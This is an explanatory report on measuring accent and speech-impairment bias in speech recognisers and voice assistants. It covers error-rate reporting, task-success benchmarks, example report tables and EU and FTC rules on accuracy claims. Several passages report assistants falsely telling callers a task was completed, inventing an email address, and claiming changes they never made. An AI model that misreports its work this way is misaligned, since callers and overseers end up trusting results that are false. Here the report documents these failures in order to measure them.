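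Patel and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate, along with the median, the standard deviation and the relative gap to the best group. The median is a poor choice for testing inclusivity because it does not reflect how high the error rates are for the worst-served speakers. The mean and the share of speakers whose WER exceeds an acceptable level are more informative. A summary measure of bias is most useful for narrowing down dozens of versions of a system. The tester should then check every group's WER before choosing one.

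## Measuring task success in voice assistants

A voice assistant can fail at a task even when its transcript is nearly perfect, because many tasks start with a step that everything else depends on, such as finding the caller's account. If the software gets one letter of an email address wrong, it can't open the account, however well it recognises the rest of the call. Other errors delay the caller by only a few seconds, because the assistant asks again and gets the word right the second time. A call with many errors of this kind can still succeed despite its poor transcript.

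When a single error can block a task, a small gap in recognition accuracy between groups can become a large gap in task success. Suppose callers have to spell out a 20-letter email address, and the software recognises each letter correctly 99% of the time for one accent and 96% for another. If the errors are independent and callers can't retry, the whole address comes out right for 82% of callers with the first accent (0.99²⁰) and 44% with the second (0.96²⁰), a gap of 38 percentage points.

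In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested 12 assistants on simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare personnel department and an IT help desk. Seven of the assistants were pipelines, in which a speech recogniser passes text to a language model and a third program reads out the reply. Pipelines that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of names, dates and codes completed 37% of their tasks, while the others completed 60%. Some of this difference may come from the language models, since there were only seven pipelines and a developer who picks a better recogniser may also pick a better language model.

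Matching critical items in the transcript would catch a wrong letter in an address, but it doesn't show whether the assistant then asks the caller to repeat the address, opens someone else's account or gives up.

### Outcomes to record for each stratum

Testers should record five outcomes for every call and report each one separately for each stratum:

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the order, booking or setting is right at the end of the call |
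| Attempts | Whether the first try worked, and how often the user had to repeat or rephrase |
| Time | Seconds from the start of the request to the correct result |
| Wrong actions | Any change the user didn't ask for, even if the assistant later reverses it |
| False reports of completion | Calls in which the assistant tells the user the task is done when it isn't |

Completion rates can hide a gap between groups because people retry failed requests. If an assistant succeeds on the first try 90% of the time for group A and 60% for group B, and each retry has the same chance of success, then 99.9% of group A and 93.6% of group B succeed within three tries. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6, but people in group B need 1.7 tries on average, compared with 1.1 for group A. Real retries probably help group B less than this, because an assistant that mishears a surname once is likely to mishear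 it again.

Repeating each task also shows how reliable an assistant is. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 met their standard for accuracy on 47% of calls. It met the standard at least once in five tries on 71% of tasks, but its estimated chance of meeting it five times in a row was 28%.

A time limit that suits fluent callers can cut off someone who speaks slowly because of dysarthria and would otherwise have completed the task, so evaluations should report completion rates with and without the limit. Average times should include incomplete calls, because otherwise a group whose hardest calls all time out would look fast.

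Testers have to check the database or the device to find out whether an assistant did what it said, because callers often can't tell. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated caller rang 14 versions of an assistant for an electricity company's customers. The caller judged 2,072 calls successful, but 1,122 of these (54%) failed the researchers' checks. In some, the assistant skipped a step, such as reading out an amount, and in others it failed to make a change. A satisfaction survey after the call would have counted all 1,122 as successes.

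### Following a lost word to a wrong action

In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace how damaged sound affects what an assistant does. In their example, a user says "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street", and the tester makes a copy of the recording with "fifteen" replaced by silence. The same assistant receives the original and the copy in separate, fresh conversations, with no earlier order on the account. If it asks for the number, a simulated user supplies it or sometimes refuses to continue.

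The scoring separates reaching the goal from task success. An assistant reaches the goal if the only active order at the end is for 15 Oak Street. It achieves task success only if it also did nothing forbidden on the way. Sending a package to number 50 and then cancelling it is a violation, and so is guessing "fifteen" correctly without asking. Ivry and colleagues illustrate the scoring with invented results for ten recordings:

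| | Original | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 10 | 8 |
| Did something forbidden | 1 | 2 |
| Task success | 9 | 6 |
| Extra turns by the user, on average | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the number removed, the assistant asks for it in eight calls, and the user gives up in two of those. In the remaining two calls, the assistant guesses correctly. Task success drops by 30 points, but checking only the final orders would show a drop of 20. It would also miss the guessing, which will eventually produce a wrong order.

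Ivry and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on real assistants, and the user's replies in their design are always clean. Someone calling from a bus would have to repeat a misheard number over the same noise, so a test with clean replies would overstate how well an assistant recovers from errors.

The method requires the same recording with and without the factor being tested. Testers can easily mix noise into a recording, but nobody can remove a speaker's accent and leave the rest unchanged. Some researchers therefore use synthetic voices, which can speak the same sentences in several accents.

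### Simulated callers in τ-Voice

The most detailed published test of how accents affect task completion is *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026). It includes 278 customer-service tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a phone company. A language model decides what the caller says, and a speech synthesiser says it. The simulated caller can interrupt, cough, murmur "mm-hmm" or say "hold on" to someone else in the room. A task counts as complete if the database ends up in the right state and the assistant has given the caller the required information.

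One study tested three voice assistants that process audio directly rather than working from a transcript: OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok Voice Agent. As a baseline, GPT-5 received the same tasks as text and completed 85%. With clean audio and American voices, the voice assistants completed 31% (Google), 49% (OpenAI) and 51% (xAI). With noise, accents and interruptions together, they completed 26%, 35% and 38% respectively. A text baseline is useful in any such test because failure on a task that also fails when typed is weak evidence of a speech problem.

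To separate the causes, the researchers added one factor at a time to the 114 shop tasks:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents cut task success by 10 points on average, interruptions and asides by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely by company, with success falling 11 points for OpenAI's assistant, 1 for Google's and 18 for xAI's. xAI's assistant was slightly ahead of Google's in clean calls but 14 points behind in accented calls.

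#### Why the losses don't add up

The three average losses add up to 21 points, but the loss with all three factors present was 17. One reason is that a call can fail only once, so noise can't cause another failure if the caller's accent has already prevented them from logging in.

Multiplying the shares of success that remain under each condition often predicts their combined effect better than adding the losses. OpenAI's assistant kept 94% of its clean success rate in noise, 84% with accents and 80% with interruptions. Multiplying these shares gives 63%, which predicts a success rate of 45% under all three conditions, given a clean rate of 71%. This matches the observed rate, while adding the losses would have predicted 42%. For Google's assistant, both methods predict 29%, and the observed rate was 30%.

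Neither method works for xAI, whose assistant completed 39% of tasks when adding predicts 32% and multiplying predicts 31%. It also did better with all three factors together than with accents alone (30%). Interruptions may have helped, since it did slightly better with them than in clean calls, but with 114 tasks these differences could be chance. Finding out how an assistant performs with accented callers in noise requires testing the two together.

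#### What went wrong in the calls

Two people reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that text models or most voice assistants could complete under easier conditions. They blamed the assistant for 77 and the simulated caller for 14. Of the assistant's 77 failures, 29 were reasoning errors, 26 were transcription errors and 12 involved invented information. The rest were timeouts and failures to respond. Logging in was the most common obstacle, because assistants got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out.

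In one call, a customer wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and correct an address. Google's assistant first searched for the account with an email address it had made up. The customer then spelled out their name and postcode. Although the assistant recognised both correctly and found the account, it made only one of the four changes the task required. It corrected the address in the customer's profile, falsely said it had corrected the orders too, and never exchanged the puzzle.

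### How far to trust the accent results

A success rate of 60% on 114 tasks has a margin of error of about ±9 points, so the true rate for OpenAI's assistant on accented speech could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 69%. Differences between conditions are less certain. If the two sets of calls were independent, the margin would be about ±12 points for both xAI's 18-point loss and OpenAI's 11-point loss, so only xAI's loss would be clearly above zero. The 17-point difference between Google's and xAI's losses would have a margin of about ±18 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions can narrow these margins.

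The researchers ran the shop tasks twice, so their results show the chance variation directly. OpenAI's assistant completed 71% of clean calls in the published table but 67.5% over both runs, so it must have completed about 64% in the other run. The two runs differed by 7 points under identical conditions, which is more than the average loss from noise.

The small number of voices is a bigger weakness than the number of tasks. The accented calls use five synthetic voices, four of which have a foreign accent: Bengali, Sichuan Mandarin, Senegalese French and Marathi-influenced Indian English. The fifth imitates an elderly white woman. With one voice per accent, a difference in success rate could come from the accent or from something else about the voice. If the tasks are divided evenly, each voice gets about 23, and the success rate for each accent would have a margin of error of about ±20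 percentage points.

The voices also differ in more than accent. The instructions for the Bengali voice describe a distracted speaker who sounds far away, and those for the Senegalese voice describe a hurried and slightly annoyed one. The clean calls use a calm man from the American Midwest and an impatient suburban woman. Some of the loss that Ray and colleagues attribute to accents may therefore come from age, mood or sound quality. They call the accent results "indicative rather than definitive". *DuplexWorld* (2026), another test with simulated callers, states in its limitations that "synthetic personas are not a speaker population".

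Bogavelli and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed traits by changing only the accent. They ran 90 tasks three times each with French-accented speech, with café noise and with both. Task completion changed as follows:

| | French accent | Café noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pipelines, average | −10 points | −10 points | −19 points |
| Three speech-to-speech models, average | No significant loss | −4 points | Within 5 points of clean |

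Speech-to-speech models take in sound and produce sound without a separate recogniser. One of the three tested was gpt-realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that lost 11 points with accents in the tests by Ray and colleagues. The French accent may have been easier than the other four, or the earlier loss may have come partly from other traits of the voices or from chance. The newer test had only 90 tasks, too few to rule out a loss of several points, so it doesn't show that accents are harmless to these models. Both studies show that one assistant's result can't be assumed to hold for another.

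### Newer assistants

Meyer and colleagues tested several newer models in September 2026, using calls that each contained two to four requests, such as disputing a bill and then changing a payment setting. xAI's Grok Voice completed the most calls (44.7%), followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Live (40.1%) and OpenAI's GPT-Live 1 (39.2%). These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks are different. Completion fell from 56% for calls with two requests to 24% for calls with four, so each accent, noise and speech-impairment group should get the same mix of tasks.

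Background speech harmed task completion much more than other background noise. Average completion across the 14 assistants was 38.7% in clean calls, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Assistants mistook the television for the caller and answered it or cut off their own replies. The background audio had 0.3% of the energy of a reference speech level, or about 25 dB less, which would count as almost clean in most transcription tests. Noise reduction was left off in some of the assistants, so better settings might help.

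The test has no accent condition, so it is unknown whether accents still affect task completion differently across the newest assistants from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The closest recent evidence is on answering questions. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* found a gap between General American and Mandarin accents of 5.7 points for gpt-realtime-2 and 4.8 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (94.6% against 89.8%). Both results come from synthetic voices, and answering a question is much easier than completing a task. Gemini 3.1 Live completed only 25.6% of tasks in the electricity calls.

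### Tests with real callers

No published test appears to compare how often current voice assistants complete tasks for real people with different accents, or for people with and without a speech impairment. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviews research up to 2 October 2026 and finds 21 benchmarks that measure what an assistant gets done. Only five use real human speech, and only one of those carries out the assistant's actions, on mock services. The search wasn't exhaustive, and small studies of older assistants may exist.

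Some studies come close to measuring task success. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* tested Siri and Google Assistant on three sets of recordings from 12, 60 and 40 second-language speakers of English, but it scored the assistants' transcriptions rather than whether they completed requests.

*VoxMind* (2026) compared human and synthetic recordings of the same 150 requests for an assistant to use a tool. On its two scores, the human recordings got 86.0% and 60.7%, while the synthetic ones got 93.3% and 67.3%. The human set includes 20 recordings with stuttering, 20 with hesitation and 20 with background noise, so the drops of about 7 points may come from these rather than from human voices in general. The stuttering seems to have been deliberate, which makes it weak evidence about people who stutter.

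A company that claims its assistant works for people with strong accents or impaired speech therefore has to recruit such people to test it. Simulated callers are still a cheap way to find broken tasks and compare versions before that test. In the test, each person gets a card with a goal, such as "move your appointment to Thursday", and uses their own words. The tester uses test accounts so that a wrong action does no harm, and resets the account before every call and checks it afterwards.

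If everyone logs in as "Sarah Jones", the test isolates the effect of how people speak. But recognisers tend to be worse at uncommon names, and some groups may have more of them, so a test with one shared name can miss part of the problem. Using people's real names raises privacy concerns. A compromise is to give each person a made-up name typical of their community, and to use shared names for some calls in every group.

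Comparing groups on task success usually takes more speakers than comparing them on WER, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. With one task per person and a success rate near 50%, detecting a 10-point gap takes 393 people per group. If each person does ten tasks and people's true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes 96 people per group.

### Accent bias in scores for spoken answers

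Some systems judge people by their speech, for example in job interviews and language tests. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. Transcript measures would not show this harm, because a recogniser could transcribe every answer perfectly and the Nigerian applicant would still get the lower score. Task success measures would not show it either, because the system produced a score, as the employer asked.

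Models may not show the same bias when answering people as when grading them. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examined how helpful speech models' replies were to users with different accents. Across 2,880 ratings, accent had no significant effect, but for LFM2-Audio, average ratings differed by 0.59 points between the Southern British and Eastern European accents. Here too, combining the results obscured a difference between models.

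Testers can measure this bias in a scoring system by having speakers from every group read the same answers, then submitting each answer as both a recording and text. The text has no accent, so the difference between the two scores estimates how much the voice changes the score. If that difference is larger for one group, something other than content is raising or lowering that group's scores.

In a language test, part of the difference may be legitimate because the test also measures pronunciation. Even then, the score should reflect how easily people can understand the speaker, not how close the accent is to an American or British one. For a job interview score meant to measure the content of an answer, the difference should be close to zero in every group.

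## Reporting results and judging a published claim

A test report should show how well the system did for each group and how certain each result is. The table below is an example, with invented numbers for an invented speech recogniser called ExampleASR 3.1. In the test, adults with five accents each made 20 recordings of calls to a bank. Before the test, the company decided that a word error rate (WER) above 15% would make a caller's transcripts unusable.

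| Accent | Speakers | Words | Pooled WER | Speaker-averaged WER | Gap to southern English, in points | Speakers above 15% WER | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern English (comparison group) | 120 | 61,200 | 5.8% | 6.0% (5.1 to 6.9) | – | 5 (4%) | 7, from 6 speakers |
| Welsh | 120 | 59,800 | 6.3% | 6.6% (5.7 to 7.5) | 0.6 (−0.7 to 1.9) | 6 (5%) | 5, from 5 speakers |
| Scottish | 120 | 57,600 | 8.7% | 9.4% (8.0 to 10.8) | 3.4 (1.7 to 5.1) | 19 (16%) | 12, from 10 speakers |
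| Indian | 120 | 58,900 | 7.9% | 8.2% (6.9 to 9.5) | 2.2 (0.7 to 3.7) | 14 (12%) | 38, from 9 speakers |
| Nigerian | 14 | 6,300 | 9.6% | 10.5% (5.3 to 15.7) | 4.5 (−0.8 to 9.8) | 3 (21%) | 0 |
| All speakers | 494 | 243,800 | 7.2% | 7.6% | – | 47 (10%) | 62, from 30 speakers |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the speaker, not the recording, as the unit. A severe failure is a recording whose transcript is empty, is in the wrong language or contains invented text.

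The groups can rank differently from one column to another. Scottish speakers have a higher average WER than Indian speakers, but Indian speakers have three times as many severe failures. Those 38 failures come from only nine people, about four each, so something in their speech or their phones probably causes the failures. The developer should listen to those recordings first.

The Nigerian row shows why the table should include the number of speakers. The system had no severe failures with these 14 people, but up to 19% of similar callers could still have at least one severe failure in 20 recordings. The report should keep the row and note that it supports no conclusion. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether the system did badly with Nigerian callers or was never tested with them.

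A test that covers several noise levels needs a table like this for each level.

### What has to accompany the table

Readers also need to know what the tester did. These entries, also invented, complete the model report:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | ExampleASR 3.1, hosted service, tested 12–14 October 2026 |
| Settings | British English selected, whole recordings, noise reduction on, stops listening after two seconds of silence |
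| Recordings | Speakers' own phones, quiet rooms, own words from a card with a goal |
| Reference transcripts | Intended, in the speaker's own grammar; two people transcribed a tenth of the recordings independently |
| Normalisation | Ignores capitals, punctuation, spelling variants, number formats and fillers; an appendix gives WER under stricter rules |
| Exclusions | 31 of 9,880 recordings, all empty files or the wrong person speaking: 7 southern English, 6 Welsh, 8 Scottish, 9 Indian, 1 Nigerian |
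| Group labels | Speakers chose an accent from a list and said where they grew up; all gave their first language |
| Not tested | Other accents, under-18s, people with a speech impairment, calls from noisy places |
| Fixed before the test | Comparison group, 15% threshold for a usable transcript, 12% limit for each group's average, 3-point margin for equal treatment |
| Evidence against the result | A pilot of version 3.0 with ten Glasgow speakers gave a WER of 14% |

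Companies tend to leave out the last entry. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, made it compulsory for one company, IntelliVision, in a case about facial recognition. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires IntelliVision to document the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number of different people in the images and any changes it made to the images. IntelliVision must also keep any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results". The order binds only IntelliVision, but a tester can use the same list for speech by replacing images with recordings.

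A model's settings can change its error rate. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) describes a live recogniser that can be set to wait for more or less audio before it commits to a word. Gatere set it to wait for about a second of further speech. A shorter wait makes the text appear sooner but generally makes recognition worse. If a company tests with the long wait and sells the product with the short one, its customers will probably see more errors than it published.

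### Wording a claim to fit the evidence

Suppose the company wants to advertise that ExampleASR "works for every accent". The invented table supports some statements and not others:

| Statement | Does the table support it? |
|---|---|
| Works for every accent | No. The test covered five accents, one of them with 14 speakers, and "works" has no limit attached |
| 93% accurate | Yes, for the test as a whole. It gives no information about any accent |
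| Average WER below 12% for southern English, Welsh, Scottish and Indian accents | Yes. The highest of the four intervals ends at 10.8% |
| As accurate for Welsh callers as for southern English callers | Yes, if the claim states the 3-point margin. The 90% interval for the gap, which an equivalence test uses, runs from −0.5 to 1.7 points |
| As accurate for Scottish callers as for southern English callers | No. The whole interval for the gap is above zero |
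| Scottish callers' WER is within 3 points of southern English callers' | Undecided. The interval runs from 1.7 to 5.1 points |
| At least nine in ten callers with each accent have a WER below 15% | No. Among Scottish speakers, 16% were above it |
| No severe failures for Nigerian callers | True of 14 people, but misleading as a claim about customers |

A version that fits the evidence is longer:

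> In October 2026, ExampleASR 3.1 averaged fewer than 12 errors per 100 words for adults with southern English, Welsh, Scottish and Indian accents calling from quiet rooms. Scottish callers had about three more errors per 100 words than southern English callers, and about one in six Scottish callers had more than 15 errors per 100 words. The test included too few Nigerian callers to give a result and no callers with other accents.

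An advert may have room only for "average word error rate below 12% for callers with southern English, Welsh, Scottish or Indian accents", with a link to the rest. That still includes the groups and the limit, so a customer can check the claim. The company has to set the 12% limit before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whatever number every group happened to pass.

Words such as "unbiased", "robust" and "inclusive" need a number with them. Müller and colleagues, for example, compared speakers on only three demographic traits and allowed a gap of 2 points, although their title, *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, suggests no difference for anyone.

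### Checking what developers have published

When a company gives error rates without intervals, a reader can estimate the margin of error for the gap between two groups as twice its standard error, or 2 × σ × √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between speakers and n is the number of speakers per group. With 20 speakers per group, the margin is about 9.5 points if σ is 15 points, and about 3.2 points if σ is 5 points, which is more likely for clear speech and a good system. A published gap smaller than the margin may be due to chance, and a real gap of that size may exist even if the company reports none. The reader can't do this calculation if the company gives only the number of recordings.

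Microsoft's announcement of MAI-Transcribe-2.5 gives a ranking without specifying accent, noise level or type of speaker, so a contact centre can't assume the ranking applies to its callers. The centre should ask Microsoft for the word error rate and number of speakers tested for each accent in the languages it uses, or run its own test.

NatWest's *Mind the Accent Gap* is much closer to the model report. It gives results for separate British accents, including an unflattering one for Scottish speakers. Its weak point is its sample of 90 speakers, which would give only 30 per accent even if there were just three accents. With 30 per accent and a σ of 5 points, the margin of error for a gap between two accents would be about 2.6 points. Further training narrowed one model's spread between accents from 2.3 to 1.5 points, and both figures are inside that margin. The narrowing is better supported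 than either figure because the same people's recordings went through the model before and after training. The study also averages each accent's results over all sound conditions, so it couldn't support a claim about, say, Welsh callers on a bad phone line.

**C-elo Labs.** Gatere's report, from July 2026, covers recognisers for three Kenyan languages, which the company built by further training an NVIDIA model. Its claims are about languages, not accents, but the same checks apply:

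| Language | WER | Character error rate, ignoring spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 43.0% | 7.8% |
| Dholuo | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Kalenjin (unfinished) | 68.7% | |

The report is unusually easy to judge because it includes a section on what it doesn't claim and discloses that the test data weren't fresh. According to that section, the results can't show that the models beat others, because a fair comparison would need the same audio, reference transcripts, normalisation, model settings and scoring code. The developers never trained on the Kikuyu and Dholuo test recordings, but they looked at the results repeatedly and made decisions based on them, which tends to make a final score too optimistic. For Kalenjin, they chose the model partly on data from the test set, so Gatere says the score isn't an independent estimate. That score also leaves out recordings whose transcripts contained digits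 or fewer than three words.

The summary of results doesn't include the number of speakers or confidence intervals, and one figure per language can't show whether a system fails on some dialects. Gatere found that word-boundary conventions strongly affect WER in these languages, so they may explain part of the difference between the two error rates, and a Kikuyu WER of 43% doesn't mean that the software misheard 43% of the words. A buyer could reasonably use these figures to decide that the software is worth trying in Kikuyu, but not to promise that it works for Kikuyu speakers in general.

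A large company's short announcement can be accurate and still be less useful to a buyer than a small company's report of high error rates. Better evidence lets a buyer work out who the system might serve badly.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets accuracy rules only for "high-risk" systems, and those rules aren't in force yet. A 2026 amendment, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

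The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and say that the list of uses within them is exhaustive. Speech recognition isn't on that list, and classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. Software intended for captioning videos is therefore outside the list, however badly it transcribes some accents.

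A recogniser can still fall under the rules as part of a larger system. According to the draft, when several AI systems work together and materially influence a decision about a person, the law treats the combination as one system. If a recogniser transcribes job interviews and another program ranks the applicants from the transcripts, the combination is a recruitment tool, which is on the list. Software that sorts emergency calls is also on the list. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system off it. The guidelines are a consultation draft, so details may change.

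For high-risk systems, two provisions come closest to requiring the kind of report described above:

- **Accuracy.** Under Article 15, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and the measures it used.
- **Groups.** Under Article 13, the instructions must describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page adds that they must give performance for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, but only "when appropriate".

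Neither article says how many speakers a test needs or how large a gap between groups can be. A provider could decide that an average is enough, and the text doesn't make clear when that would be wrong. Technical standards may eventually fill in some of this. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, points to a European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, that was still in development when the agency wrote its guide. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management.

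Ethnicity and speech impairment are sensitive personal data under EU law. The amendment adds Article 4a, which lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, including in systems that aren't high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be one that could harm people's health, safety or rights or amount to illegal discrimination. The tester has to restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards, and show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The provider also can't pass the data to other parties, which could be a problem for a tester who sends recordings to an outside transcription service. Article 4a doesn't require providers of systems that aren't high-risk to do this testing.

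### US action on unsupported claims

The FTC can act against a false claim about software without a special AI law, because US law already bans deceptive advertising. Three recent cases are relevant to claims about speech recognition, though none involved the technology itself.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it said had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this or for its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that the settlement, in which IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, became final in January 2025. The order bars IntelliVision from claiming that its software is accurate or unbiased unless it already has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It defines this as objective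 testing by qualified people, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to say in this case that "unbiased" must mean equal error rates, since people disagree about what bias is. But he reasoned that because IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. The software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race. By the same reasoning, a company that says its recogniser "works for every accent" without defining "works" could have to show both that no accent has a high WER and that no accent does much worse than another. It would have less to prove if it stated its WER limit and the margin it allows between accents.

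accessiBe claimed that its plug-in could make any website meet the main accessibility guidelines for people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that it didn't do so for all of them. According to the FTC's *accessiBe Inc* page, the order became final in April 2025, and the company had to pay $1 million. The FTC also barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its products can make any website compliant or keep it compliant over time. A speech company that promises to serve "everyone", or to keep doing so after updates, makes the same two kinds of claim.

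Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. A speech recogniser can similarly score well on one kind of speech and poorly on the speech of its customers. The FTC says its final order stops Workado from advertising accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

Neither the AI Act nor any of these orders sets a maximum WER for speech recognition or a maximum gap between groups. The FTC asks whether a company has evidence for its claims, so a company that makes no claim about accents avoids that question. Buyers who want a certain level of accuracy for particular groups have to write it into the contract.

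### Why a result expires

A test result applies to one version of a system with one set of settings. An update can lower the overall WER and still make recognition worse for one group. Metzger and colleagues measured larger setbacks for minority accents, so an old result is weakest as evidence for the groups that most need that evidence.

Changes outside the recogniser can have the same effect. A company might shorten the silence after which the system stops listening, which would make replies faster but cut off people who pause to find words. It might also start splitting audio into chunks or turn on noise reduction. The provider of a hosted service can also change the model without changing the product name. A report should therefore give the exact dates of the test, as Alsayegh and Masood did.

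Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe changes the provider planned in advance, as well as maintenance such as software updates. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers also need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and the law firm Steptoe reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

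### Setting a retest

The cheapest retest runs the old and new versions on the same recordings, so that differences between speakers largely cancel out. The company chooses the largest rise in WER it will accept, such as 1 point, and requires the data to rule out a larger rise in every group. The number of speakers needed per group comes from the formula for floor claims, n = (zα + zβ)² × s² / m², where m is now the largest acceptable rise and s is the standard deviation of the change in each speaker's WER. If the same speakers' WERs in the two versions have a correlation of 0.9, the invented test above needs these numbers:

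| Accent | Standard deviation between speakers | Standard deviation of the change | Speakers needed to rule out a 1-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern English | 5 points | 2.2 points | 31 |
| Welsh | 5 points | 2.2 points | 31 |
| Scottish | 8 points | 3.6 points | 80 |
| Indian | 7 points | 3.1 points | 61 |
| Nigerian | 9 points | 4.0 points | 101 |

The 120 speakers in each of the four large groups are enough, because an update that makes no difference to any group will pass in all four about nine times in ten. With only 14 Nigerian speakers, the test could rule out only a rise of about 3 points or more. The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption and could be much lower when a company replaces the whole model, so the tester should calculate s from the first retest.

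A retest should count severe failures too, since a new version can get fewer spoken words wrong but add more words that nobody said. It should also use the settings customers will have, even if the old test used different ones.

The tester should repeat the full test when the system gets a new model, changes how it handles silence or noise, or moves into a region with different accents. A hosted service may change without notice, so the tester can send it the same 200 recordings every week and compare the transcripts with the previous week's. Some services give slightly different output each time, so the tester should first run the set several times in one day to measure normal variation. If a weekly change is larger than that, the tester should run the full test.

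Test recordings become less useful over time. Developers who keep checking their progress against the same recordings, as at C-elo Labs, will gradually fit the system to them. Sending the recordings to a company that trains on customers' audio has the same effect faster. The tester can keep a third of the speakers out of routine retests, use their recordings only for published claims, and recruit some new people each year. People with conditions such as ALS need new recordings more often.

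The published claim should state when it expires. For ExampleASR, the company could add: "Valid for version 3.1 until 31 October 2027. We will withdraw this claim if we change the model and have not repeated the test." If a retest finds that Scottish callers' WER has risen by more than the accepted amount, the company can go back to the old version, fix the new one or publish the worse figure. An inconclusive result counts as a failure until testing more speakers resolves it.
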